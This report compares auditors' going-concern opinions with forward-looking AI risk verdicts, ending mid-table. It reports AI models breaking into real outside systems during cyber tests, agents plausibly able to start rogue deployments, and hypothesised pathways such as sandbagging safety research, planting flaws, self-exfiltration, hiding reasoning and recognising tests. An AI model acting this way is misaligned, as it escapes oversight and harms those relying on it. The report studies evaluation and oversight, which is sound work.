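# Forward-looking judgments in AI evaluations and the record of going-concern opinions

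## What a going-concern opinion is, and the question it raises for AI evaluators

A going-concern opinion is a warning, in an auditor's report on a company's accounts, of serious doubt about whether the company can stay in business over a set period, usually about a year. Auditors have issued these warnings for decades, and for much of that time researchers have compared them with what later happened to the companies. Developers and governments are now asking people who evaluate advanced AI models for a similar judgment. They increasingly want to know how likely a model is to cause catastrophic harm after release, as well as how it did on its tests.

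An auditor who writes that a company held $9 million in cash on 31 December is reporting a present-tense finding, a statement of what someone observed or tested. If the auditor adds that the company may not survive the coming year, that is a forward-looking verdict, a judgment about what will or may happen. AI evaluators also move from findings to verdicts. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 96 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. This is a finding, and anyone with the transcripts can check the count. If the evaluator then concludes that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe once millions of people use it, that is a verdict. It depends on assumptions that can't be checked by recounting the refusals, such as who will use the model, how hard they will try to get around its safeguards and how long those safeguards will hold.

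Auditors make forward-looking judgments in public, about clients who pay their fees. The lessons for AI evaluators depend on exactly what a going-concern opinion claims, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Audits and the going-concern assumption

In an audit, an accountant from outside a company examines the financial statements its management has prepared. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly under the accounting rules. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets auditing standards used across much of the world, treats as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Because auditors test samples and rely on documents the company supplies, even a competent audit can miss a material misstatement (one big enough to influence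 somebody relying on the accounts).

Most of this work looks backwards, but valuing a company's assets requires an assumption about its future. A half-built machine is worth much more to a factory that will finish it than at a liquidator's auction. Accountants normally assume that the company is a "going concern", meaning that it will carry on. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), or ISA 570, that assumption stays appropriate unless management intends to liquidate the company or stop trading, or has no realistic alternative to doing so. A company in deep trouble can therefore still properly use the assumption, and the auditor's warning then accompanies accounts that are otherwise correct.

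### The judgment, step by step

Auditors of American listed companies follow AS 2415, the going-concern standard of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors in much of the rest of the world follow ISA 570. The sequence of steps is roughly the same under both.

An auditor's going-concern assessment starts with warning signs. The PCAOB's examples include recurring losses, loan defaults, work stoppages and the loss of a key patent or customer. The IAASB's longer list includes suppliers switching from credit to cash on delivery, and cyberattacks that interrupt the business for a sustained time. One sign may mean little, so auditors weigh them together. The PCAOB does not require any procedure designed solely to find going-concern problems, because it expects ordinary audit work to reveal them. The IAASB now requires procedures aimed at the question, and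 it wants auditors to identify the warning signs before they consider whether any rescue plan would offset them.

Under the international standard, the company also has to assess its own prospects, and the auditor examines the method, main assumptions and data. If the analysis is thin, the auditor has no duty to fix it. If management refuses to make any assessment, the auditor may have to decline to give an opinion on the accounts. The IAASB tells auditors to watch for bias, such as managers preferring their own assumptions to available market data, and suggests comparing last year's assumptions with what happened.

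Managers of troubled companies usually have rescue plans, such as selling a building, refinancing a loan, postponing spending or bringing in new shareholders. The auditor next asks whether these plans would be enough, whether they are feasible, and whether management has the intent and ability to carry them out. When the IAASB consulted on the new standard, some respondents objected that intent is only a desire, which can easily change, and that auditors would struggle to find evidence of it. Others wanted something firmer from outside backers, such as a signed commitment. The board kept intent in the standard and left the amount of evidence to the auditor's judgment.

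If doubt remains after considering management's plans, the auditor checks that the notes to the accounts explain the trouble and what management means to do about it. If the notes leave this out, the auditor gives a qualified or adverse opinion, which means that the accounts themselves are materially wrong. If the plans have removed the doubt, the auditor still considers whether readers need to know about the trouble.

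The last step is to word the warning. An American report must use the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern" in a titled paragraph straight after the opinion on the accounts. The PCAOB rules out conditional wording, such as saying there will be substantial doubt unless the company finds new money, because the doubt must either exist or not exist on the date of the report. Auditors following international standards put the warning under the heading "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern". Under both systems, the opinion on the accounts stays favourable if the company has properly disclosed its trouble.

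### Thresholds and horizons

AS 2415 doesn't define "substantial doubt" or set a percentage for it. The American accounting rule for managers is a little more definite. According to Weaver's *Assessing Going Concern Issues in an Audit*, a guide from an accounting firm, substantial doubt under that rule means that the company will "probably" be unable to meet its obligations as they fall due.

The international threshold is a "material uncertainty", which the IAASB defines by the size of the potential impact and the likelihood of the events behind it. The test is whether, without management's plans to reduce the impact, the company "may be unable" to pay what it owes and continue operating. The board wrote its own definition because the main accounting frameworks used the term without defining it. Its draft referred only to size, and it added likelihood after consultation. "May be unable"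 looks like an easier test to meet than "probably", but neither phrase comes with a number, and two careful auditors could disagree about whether the same company meets the test.

The horizon, the period that the verdict covers, varies too. For American auditors, the PCAOB sets a maximum of one year from the date of the accounts. Companies publish their accounts some time after that date, so part of the year has gone before anyone can read the warning. For American managers, the year starts on the day the company issues the accounts, under a rule known as ASU 2014-15, which the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020) compares with the auditor's duty. The IAASB sets a minimum of twelve months from the date on which the company approves the accounts. The table applies each rule to accounts dated 31 December that the company approves and issues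 on 31 March.

| Rule | Who applies it | Length and starting point | Where the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2415 | Auditors of US listed companies | At most one year from the date of the accounts | 31 December, nine months after issue |
| ASU 2014-15 | Managers under US accounting rules | One year from issue | 31 March of the next year |
| ISA 570 (Revised 2024) | Auditors under international standards | At least twelve months from approval | 31 March of the next year, or later |

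Under international standards, auditors need only ask managers what they know about problems beyond that period. Some companies choose to assess a longer one. *Going concern assessment extension requests*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes assessments of fifteen months or more, often made because a regulator or trade body wants reassurance about the company's resilience. British auditors must cover whatever period management chooses, and the ICAEW cautions that the information becomes less reliable as the period lengthens.

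### An invented company

Tarnbrook is an imaginary listed company that makes hospital refrigerators. It closes its books on 31 December with $9 million in cash. It is losing $1 million of cash a month and owes its bank $14 million, due on 30 September. By 31 March, when the directors approve the accounts, it has $6 million left. If nothing changes, Tarnbrook will run out of cash on the day the loan is due.

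The auditor has two warning signs, steady cash losses and a large debt close to maturity, which together are plainly serious. Management has three plans. It has signed a contract to sell a warehouse for $8 million in June, begun cost cuts that should halve the monthly loss from April, and asked the bank for two more years to repay. The auditor reads the sale contract, checks whether the buyer can pay, compares management's past savings forecasts with the savings it actually made, and finds no problems. On 30 September Tarnbrook should then have its $6 million, plus $8 million from the warehouse, less $3 million of further losses, for a total of $11 million against a debt of $14 million.

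The outcome therefore depends on the bank, whose loan officer is friendly on the telephone but will put nothing in writing. In this situation, the IAASB says, the missing confirmation may be a gap in the evidence, and the auditor should find out why the lender is reluctant and whether the company has another source of money. Tarnbrook has no other source. The auditor concludes that a material uncertainty exists, or in American terms that substantial doubt remains. The notes to the accounts describe the loan, the $3 million gap and the talks with the bank, so the disclosure is adequate. The auditor gives a favourable opinion on the accounts and adds a going-concern warning.

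If the loan were instead due on 15 February of the following year, Tarnbrook would still be several million dollars short on that day. An auditor working under ISA 570 has to look at least as far as 31 March and would count the shortfall. Under a literal reading of AS 2415, an American auditor would look no further than 31 December, when Tarnbrook would still have $9.5 million in hand. American managers would have to assess the February repayment, and the auditor would have to check what they disclosed about it, but the auditor's own test for a warning would stop six weeks before the loan was due.

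### How the rules reached their present form

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) used to write the auditing standards for all American companies. Its Statement on Auditing Standards 34, published as *Auditor's considerations when a question arises about an entity's continued existence* (1981), focused more narrowly on whether a company in danger could recover the recorded value of its assets and had classified its assets and debts properly than on whether it would survive. In *Bankruptcy Prediction Models and Going Concern Audit Opinions*, John Stephen Grice calls the auditor's duty under this rule passive and explains that auditors had to consider a company's survival only if contrary information surfaced during the audit. Even then, they had to change their report only if they had questions about the asset values as well as substantial doubt about the company's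 survival.

SAS 59, which the AICPA issued in 1988 (*Statements on Auditing Standards* (1988)), removed both limits. Auditors now had to evaluate in every audit whether there was substantial doubt, and that doubt alone was enough for a warning. The pressure for this change came from the expectations gap, which is accountants' term for the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do. Grice cites an earlier analysis by Carmichael and Pany that treated cases where bankrupt companies had received no warning as central to that gap.

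That text is still largely in force. The PCAOB adopted the AICPA's standards in April 2003, on what it called an interim basis. SAS 59 became the PCAOB's *AU Section 341* and is now AS 2415, with its original effective date of 1 January 1989. The accounting rules around the standard have changed more than the standard itself. Until ASU 2014-15, it had no counterpart in American accounting rules, which gave managers no explicit duty to evaluate going concern. When that duty was introduced, PCAOB staff told auditors to keep following their existing standard, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The AICPA, which still sets standards for audits of private companies, revised its own version in 2017 to fit the new accounting rule.

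The PCAOB may yet follow. Its agenda as of November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists going concern as an active project. One aim is to coordinate the auditor's duties better with management's, which might close gaps like the one in Tarnbrook's February loan. The staff are still evaluating comments and drawing up a plan. They are also considering alignment with ISA 570, and so is the AICPA's standards board, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

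The international revision went further. The IAASB began work on it in 2020, after a run of corporate failures, and all 18 members approved it in December 2024. It applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to the audit of the 2027 accounts, and shareholders will see the result in 2028. Britain's Financial Reporting Council published a matching national version in April 2026 (FRC 2026).

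Its most visible change is that almost every auditor's report will now have a going-concern section. Under the older approach, which the IAASB calls "exception-based", a report raised specific going-concern matters only when there was a problem. The staff guidance in the IAASB's *Reporting Going Concern Matters in the Auditor's Report* (2025) gives two exceptions, which apply unless local law overrides them. One is a report in which the auditor declines to give any opinion, because a going-concern section would lend credibility to figures that the auditor could not vouch for. The other is a report on a company that should not have used the going-concern assumption. In that case the auditor gives an adverse opinion instead.

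In a clean report, the auditor will state that the going-concern assumption is appropriate, that the audit identified no material uncertainty, and that these conclusions do not guarantee the company's survival. For a listed company, if management needed significant judgment to conclude that there was no material uncertainty (which the board informally calls a "close call"), the auditor must also describe how the audit team evaluated that conclusion. If Tarnbrook's bank had agreed to an extension days before the accounts came out, and the company's survival still depended on optimistic cost cuts, readers would probably learn of it from this description.

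Regulators and investors mostly favored an explicit statement. Opponents told the IAASB that a standard paragraph in every report would become boilerplate that readers skip. They also worried that people would take it for a promise about the company's future, and the board added the sentence about guarantees in response.

### Whether the opinion is a prediction

The PCAOB states that the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events." The IAASB goes further and says the auditor "cannot predict" them. If a company collapses a few months after a clean opinion, that alone does not show that the auditor did poor work, because a clean opinion is not assurance that the company will survive.

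The disclaimers can be defended on the ground that an auditor makes a judgment on a particular date from the evidence available then. Tarnbrook's auditor had a debt, a shortfall and a bank that would not commit itself, and those facts justified doubt on 31 March whatever the bank decided in June. On this view, the opinion describes the evidence at that date, and later events cannot make it false. The disclaimers are also convenient for auditors. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, a review of 172 research papers by Geiger, Gold and Wallage, notes that an auditor often faces costly lawsuits and serious damage to its reputation when a client fails after a clean opinion.

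Researchers have nonetheless scored the opinions as predictions since at least 1974, when Altman and McGough compared auditors' reports on 34 bankrupt companies with the output of a statistical model. The opinions suit this kind of scoring because the warning has a standard wording, a date and a fixed horizon, and the company later either fails or does not. There are four possible results, since a company can fail or survive with or without a warning.

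| | Company survives the period | Company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | False alarm (Type I error) | Warning followed by failure |
| Clean opinion | Clean opinion followed by survival | Missed failure (Type II error) |

A false alarm is a going-concern opinion on a company that then survives the period studied. A missed failure is a clean opinion on a company that then fails. Geiger and colleagues follow the literature in using the statistical names for these cases, but insist that neither is an error by the auditor, since no auditing standard has ever required auditors to predict whether a company will survive. Researchers usually count false alarms as a share of the companies that received going-concern opinions, and missed failures as a share of the companies that failed. The sum of the two percentages is therefore not meaningful, and one can be high while the other is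 low.

The standard-setters are right about any single company. If Tarnbrook's bank relents and the company survives, it appears in the table as a false alarm even though its auditor followed the rules. Suppose an auditor issues warnings for 100 companies, each with a 30 per cent chance of failing within the year. About 70 will survive, so the false-alarm rate will be about 70 per cent even if the auditor judged every case perfectly. That rate comes entirely from the level of risk at which the auditor chose to warn. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

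But the disclaimer is a much weaker defense when we look across many companies. If companies with warnings failed no more often than similar companies without them, lenders could ignore the warnings. Judgments about evidence should have some relationship to outcomes, so counting outcomes is a fair way to check them, as long as we don't treat the count as a grade for each auditor. A large literature examines how often companies failed after warnings and after clean opinions.

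### The same problem in AI evaluation

An AI evaluator can make the same defence as an auditor. A verdict of "low risk" rests on the evidence available on a given date, and a later disaster would not by itself prove it unreasonable. Readers will treat the verdict as a forecast anyway, because they have to decide whether to release, buy or restrict the model. They could also ask the auditor's own questions about it: what level of risk counts as low, what period the verdict covers, whether it counts safeguards that the developer has promised but not yet built, and whether the evaluator formed the judgment independently or reviewed one that the developer had already written.

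Published work compares AI evaluation with financial auditing in general terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors of the most advanced systems, partly because users, investors and insurers need a way to verify that promised safeguards exist. It mostly calls for findings about the present. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) draws instead on internal auditors, who work inside a company and report to its board on how well it manages risk. No published work appears to apply the research on going-concern opinions to AI evaluation by name. This report makes that narrower comparison.

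## How forward-looking verdicts on AI models are reached today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already publishes forward-looking verdicts on them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts in ways its makers would reject. The company's previous report, dated February, had rated the same risk "very low". The August report gives the company's own argument, over 186 pages, about how dangerous its models are. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reviewed parts of that argument.

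This division of work resembles the one under ISA 570. Anthropic's role is like that of managers, who assess their own company's prospects, and METR's is closest to that of the auditor, who examines the managers' assessment. Neither has a comparable standard to follow.

### What the rating measures

Anthropic assessed its position as of 15 July 2026, a month before publication. The assessment covered threats from misalignment, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is mainly about two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model the company calls "Model 2". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, described Model 2 as apparently the more powerful.

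The worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so raise the risk of serious harm later. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. The false results would not hurt anyone immediately, but they might lead people to trust a more dangerous model. Anthropic lists eight such pathways. A model might hold back effort on safety research or deliberately undermine it. It might plant flaws in code or in training data to help a later model. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It might also interfere with research at another AI developer, or with decisions in a major government.

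Anthropic defines the risk as the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned computations in the models it covers. "Expected" means each possible harm is weighted by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous catastrophe still matters. "Unmitigated" means the harm that remains after safeguards. The rating therefore already reflects safeguards, much as an auditor's opinion reflects a rescue plan that looks likely to succeed.

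A computation is "misaligned" if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes and careless code don't count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the definition but objects to the narrow focus on intentional harm. He points to recent incidents at OpenAI in which, as he reads them, most of the damage was incidental to the models' goals.

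### From eight claims to one word

Anthropic splits the total risk into parts and argues that each part is small. The first split is a sum:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

The company then divides the risk through the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is known, because Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Of the unknown misalignment that would be severe, some would be pervasive, showing up across many kinds of input, and some would be context-dependent, appearing in conditions so narrow that testing could plausibly miss it. For each type, the risk is a product:

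risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Most of Anthropic's numbered claims put a word on one of these factors.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
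| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Included in the next column | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Mowshowitz points out that the formulas are accounting identities, so they are true by definition. The hard part is choosing the values to put into them.

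The remaining claim, Claim 1, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. The company's evidence is that in tests the models are poor at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. A long period in which nobody sees misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little to see, but much weaker evidence if the model can hide what it does. Most of the other claims depend on this one, and Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail if it were false.

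An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on Claim 1, the assumption that models cannot hide misbehaviour. Suppose that, if the claim is true, there is a 1 per cent chance of severe hidden misalignment and safeguards would miss 10 per cent of the harm, so the expected harm is 0.1 per cent of the worst case. Suppose that, if it is false, the figures are 10 per cent and 90 per cent, so the expected harm is 9 per cent of the worst case. An evaluator who is 95 per cent sure of the claim should then expect about 0.5 per cent of the worst case, five times the figure for an evaluator who takes it for granted. Most of that expected harm comes from the 5 per cent chance that the claim is false.

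Claim 3 has a similar weakness. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experiments in training models to misbehave, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates the conclusion of each argument alone as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can make a strong case if they are independent, but the argument from earlier models also depends on Claim 1, because it assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in those models.

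In its case for the safeguards, Anthropic argues that for most of the threats it considers reversible, a misaligned model would have to try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where the company is watching, and the company would notice at least one and could then stop the harm. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice, because he thinks dangerous misbehaviour might look much like the minor misbehaviour it already sees and tolerates.

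He also had a recent example of misbehaviour that went unnoticed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts afterwards. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

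Incidents like these changed the rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as attributing the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. The Next Web concluded that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence, but the two are hard to separate here, because the incidents were evidence about whether Anthropic notices what its models do, and the rest of the argument relies on Anthropic noticing.

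Mowshowitz also noticed a simpler problem with "very low" under this formula. Anthropic's own Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk must be at least "low".

### METR's five reviews

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk cases between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Claim under review | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
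|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Broad agreement, with reservations |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Unredacted report, other nonpublic evidence, METR's own tests | Broad agreement, with reservations |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D is very low | The report, nonpublic material, METR's own tests | Agreement with the conclusion, but the report's evidence is inadequate |
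| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | The internal version of the report only | Agreement as a "best guess", with low confidence in the method |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated R&D is low | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Agreement that risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for duties that might later arise under the company's safety policy. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that sabotage, Anthropic's term at the time for harmful autonomous action by a model, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic also meant the conclusion to apply to future models within a stated scope. An auditor's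 opinion, by contrast, covers one company's accounts for one period and does not extend to future accounts.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 based its case on expectations drawn from earlier models and the training process, on tests of the model's behaviour, and on the model's inability to undermine those tests. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of this case, dated 11 February and 3 March. It also drew on its own work, including an estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's main reservations were about misbehaviour that might have gone undetected and about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will look too good.

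METR was much harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that its own earlier research had found people's answers to similar surveys poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which could shift the result by about six percentage points in a survey of 16 people.

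METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had concentrated on the full automation of AI research, but AI could greatly speed up that research before it could do all of it, and that could also be dangerous. METR recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers, and other measures that would give earlier notice of progress.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would "likely disagree" with that conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. By May, METR also had the results of its own tests, and no public reports had emerged of the model automating any key field in the months since its release.

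### Conclusion, argument and evidence

A reviewer who writes "we agree" may therefore mean that the conclusion is right, that the developer's argument alone justifies believing it, or that the evidence would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

A conclusion can be sound even when the argument given for it is not. Suppose the directors of Tarnbrook, the imaginary maker of hospital refrigerators, write that the company will survive because the bank has always been helpful. They forget to mention that a wealthy shareholder has signed a binding promise to repay the loan, but the auditor discovers it. The promise makes their conclusion sound, even though the reason they gave was bad.

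If a model's risk were higher than believed, the evidence would reveal it only with some probability. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test never flags a safe one. If the test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it catches only 20 per cent, the chance is still about 8 per cent. An evaluator could truthfully report a pass in both cases, so a reader also needs to know how often the test catches dangerous models.

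In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. It also thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR returned to the misalignment rating in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

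Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Agreement on that basis gets weaker with every more capable release, whereas a judgment based on good safeguards might carry over to the next model if the safeguards do. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its own report, which is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up.

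In November, METR returned to automated R&D with far more access than before. It had data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not.

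The threshold is a pace of progress twice what it was before AI was helping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. METR gave an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the range is so wide and the estimate is for a date three months later, it can't establish whether the pace had doubled by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study as showing that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold.

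METR's two findings in November are compatible. A company can miss a loan payment, which is on the PCAOB's list of warning signs, and still be very likely to survive the year. Crossing the early-warning threshold is similar in that it concerns the state of the AI company's research at a given date, so better measurement could in principle settle whether it has happened. The rating of catastrophic risk depends on what people and models do next.

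Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but can check little of the argument behind it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity before the November review, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, she wrote, it would be very hard for anyone to tell whether they had investigated well, or to spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company.

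### Verdicts on other developers

METR has also issued its own verdict across several companies, instead of reviewing what one company had written. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without their developer's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against efforts to shut it down.

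That verdict is easier to interpret than "low" because METR named an event, said which version of it was plausible and which was not, and specified the month the judgment applied to. It did not give a single rating for the chance of catastrophe.

Other developers also make forward-looking judgments, usually in a different form. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks under which they ask whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Judging the safeguards good enough is a verdict about the future, but it is tied to the release decision and covers one type of danger at a time. Cotra thinks that safety claims across the industry are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

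Government institutes mostly publish findings. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 had acted against real targets outside the test. Unlike Anthropic, such institutes do not usually give an overall rating of the catastrophic risk from a named model.

### How these verdicts compare with a going-concern opinion

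An auditor's report either contains a going-concern warning or does not, whereas Anthropic rates risk on a scale of words. Its August ratings were all at the bottom of that scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that two of the ratings got worse but neither rose above "low". A lender who reads "substantial doubt" knows that the auditor has reached the point of warning, but a reader who sees a rating go from "very low" to "low" learns only that the rated risk has increased.

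Neither "low" nor "substantial doubt" has a number attached to it. "Low" is also harder to interpret because it describes probability multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous disaster and a one-in-ten chance of a much smaller one could get the same rating, though a reader might want to respond to them quite differently. Going-concern opinions are about a single kind of event, so the reader has to guess only the probability.

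Auditors also work to thresholds that somebody else wrote. Tarnbrook's directors can argue with their auditor about whether a material uncertainty exists, but they can't redefine the term. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, and in the August report it revised two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording may well have needed improvement, and Mowshowitz thinks the new wording on AI research is fine, though harder to follow. But he expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in some apparently harmless way, any leading developer would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the event.

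The horizons differ even more. A going-concern opinion covers about a year. Anthropic's rating starts on 15 July and covers the models the company had then. It leaves out the dangers of future models, except where a present model might corrupt a later one. The rating has no clear end date, because the models could remain in use for months and the harm from falsified safety research might arrive long after they are retired. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over months, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster.

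The outside review also comes late. METR published its opinions on the July models' misalignment in October and on their automation of research in November, when part of the period they covered had already passed. The delay can help the reviewer, as it did in May, when several uneventful months counted in the model's favour, but it makes the opinion less useful to anyone who had to decide in August. An auditor's warning is late too, but it is published with the accounts rather than three months later.

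METR's wording is also harder to compare across reviews than the auditor's standard phrases. Its verdicts include "agree", "best guess" and "plausible", and a reader has to study each review to learn how confident METR was. However, the free wording let METR tell readers in May that Anthropic was probably right but had not shown it, which an auditor could not have done with any standard phrase in AS 2415.

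The AI verdicts also depend heavily on conditions, whereas the PCAOB does not allow conditional wording in a going-concern warning. When Anthropic rates the risk after safeguards as low, it assumes that the safeguards are in place and work as described. In the same August report, it raised an earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons because it had discovered a gap in one of its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The earlier rating had relied on the mistaken finding that the filter was working at the time.

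## How well going-concern opinions have predicted failure

Between 2000 and 2010, American auditors issued going-concern opinions on about three in five of the public companies that went bankrupt within the following year, and on almost one in six of those that did not. These figures come from *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013), which reviews earlier research and adds a count of 88,359 company-years. A company-year is one company's audit report for one year, so the same company can appear many times.

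### The American record

The count included 396 bankruptcies. Auditors had warned about 60.1 per cent of the companies that went bankrupt and 15.7 per cent of those that survived the year. The numbers in the table below are calculated from these percentages, so rounding could put some of the larger ones off by a few dozen.

| | Bankrupt within a year | Survived the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
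| Going-concern opinion | 238 | 13,810 | 14,048 |
| Clean opinion | 158 | 74,153 | 74,311 |
| Total | 396 | 87,963 | 88,359 |

Of the companies with a warning, 238 out of 14,048 went bankrupt within a year, or about 1.7 per cent. Of those with a clean opinion, 158 out of 74,311 did, or about 0.2 per cent. The warnings were informative, since bankruptcy was about eight times as common after a warning as after a clean opinion.

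Yet 98.3 per cent of the warned companies survived the year. A lender who refused to deal with any of them would have avoided 238 bankruptcies but turned away 13,810 survivors, or 58 for each bankruptcy avoided. The lender would still have been exposed to the 158 companies that failed after a clean opinion.

The American accounting rule for managers defines substantial doubt using the word "probably", which is hard to reconcile with the survival rate. That rule came after the period the count covers, and it concerns missed payments, which need not end in bankruptcy because lenders often prefer to renegotiate. Even so, a reader who took a warning to mean that bankruptcy was more likely than not would have been badly wrong.

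### Why survival is the usual result

Bankruptcy was rare, with a base rate of 0.45 per cent, or about one company-year in 223. Auditors issued about 35 warnings for every bankruptcy. Even if they had issued the same number of warnings and included all 396 companies that went bankrupt, about 97 per cent of the warned companies would still have survived.

We can separate the quality of the warnings from the rarity of the event by using odds:

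odds of bankruptcy after a warning = odds before it × (share of failures with a warning ÷ share of survivors with a warning)

Before we know what the auditor wrote, the odds of bankruptcy are 396 to 87,963, or about 1 to 222. The fraction in brackets is 60.1 divided by 15.7, or about 3.8. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 58, which is the 1.7 per cent in the table. (The multiplier is 3.8 and not eight because this calculation compares warned companies with the average company, whereas the earlier one compared them with companies that had clean opinions.)

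If the multiplier stayed at 3.8, the same kind of warning would mean very different things in different populations.

| Companies that fail in a year | Warned companies that fail |
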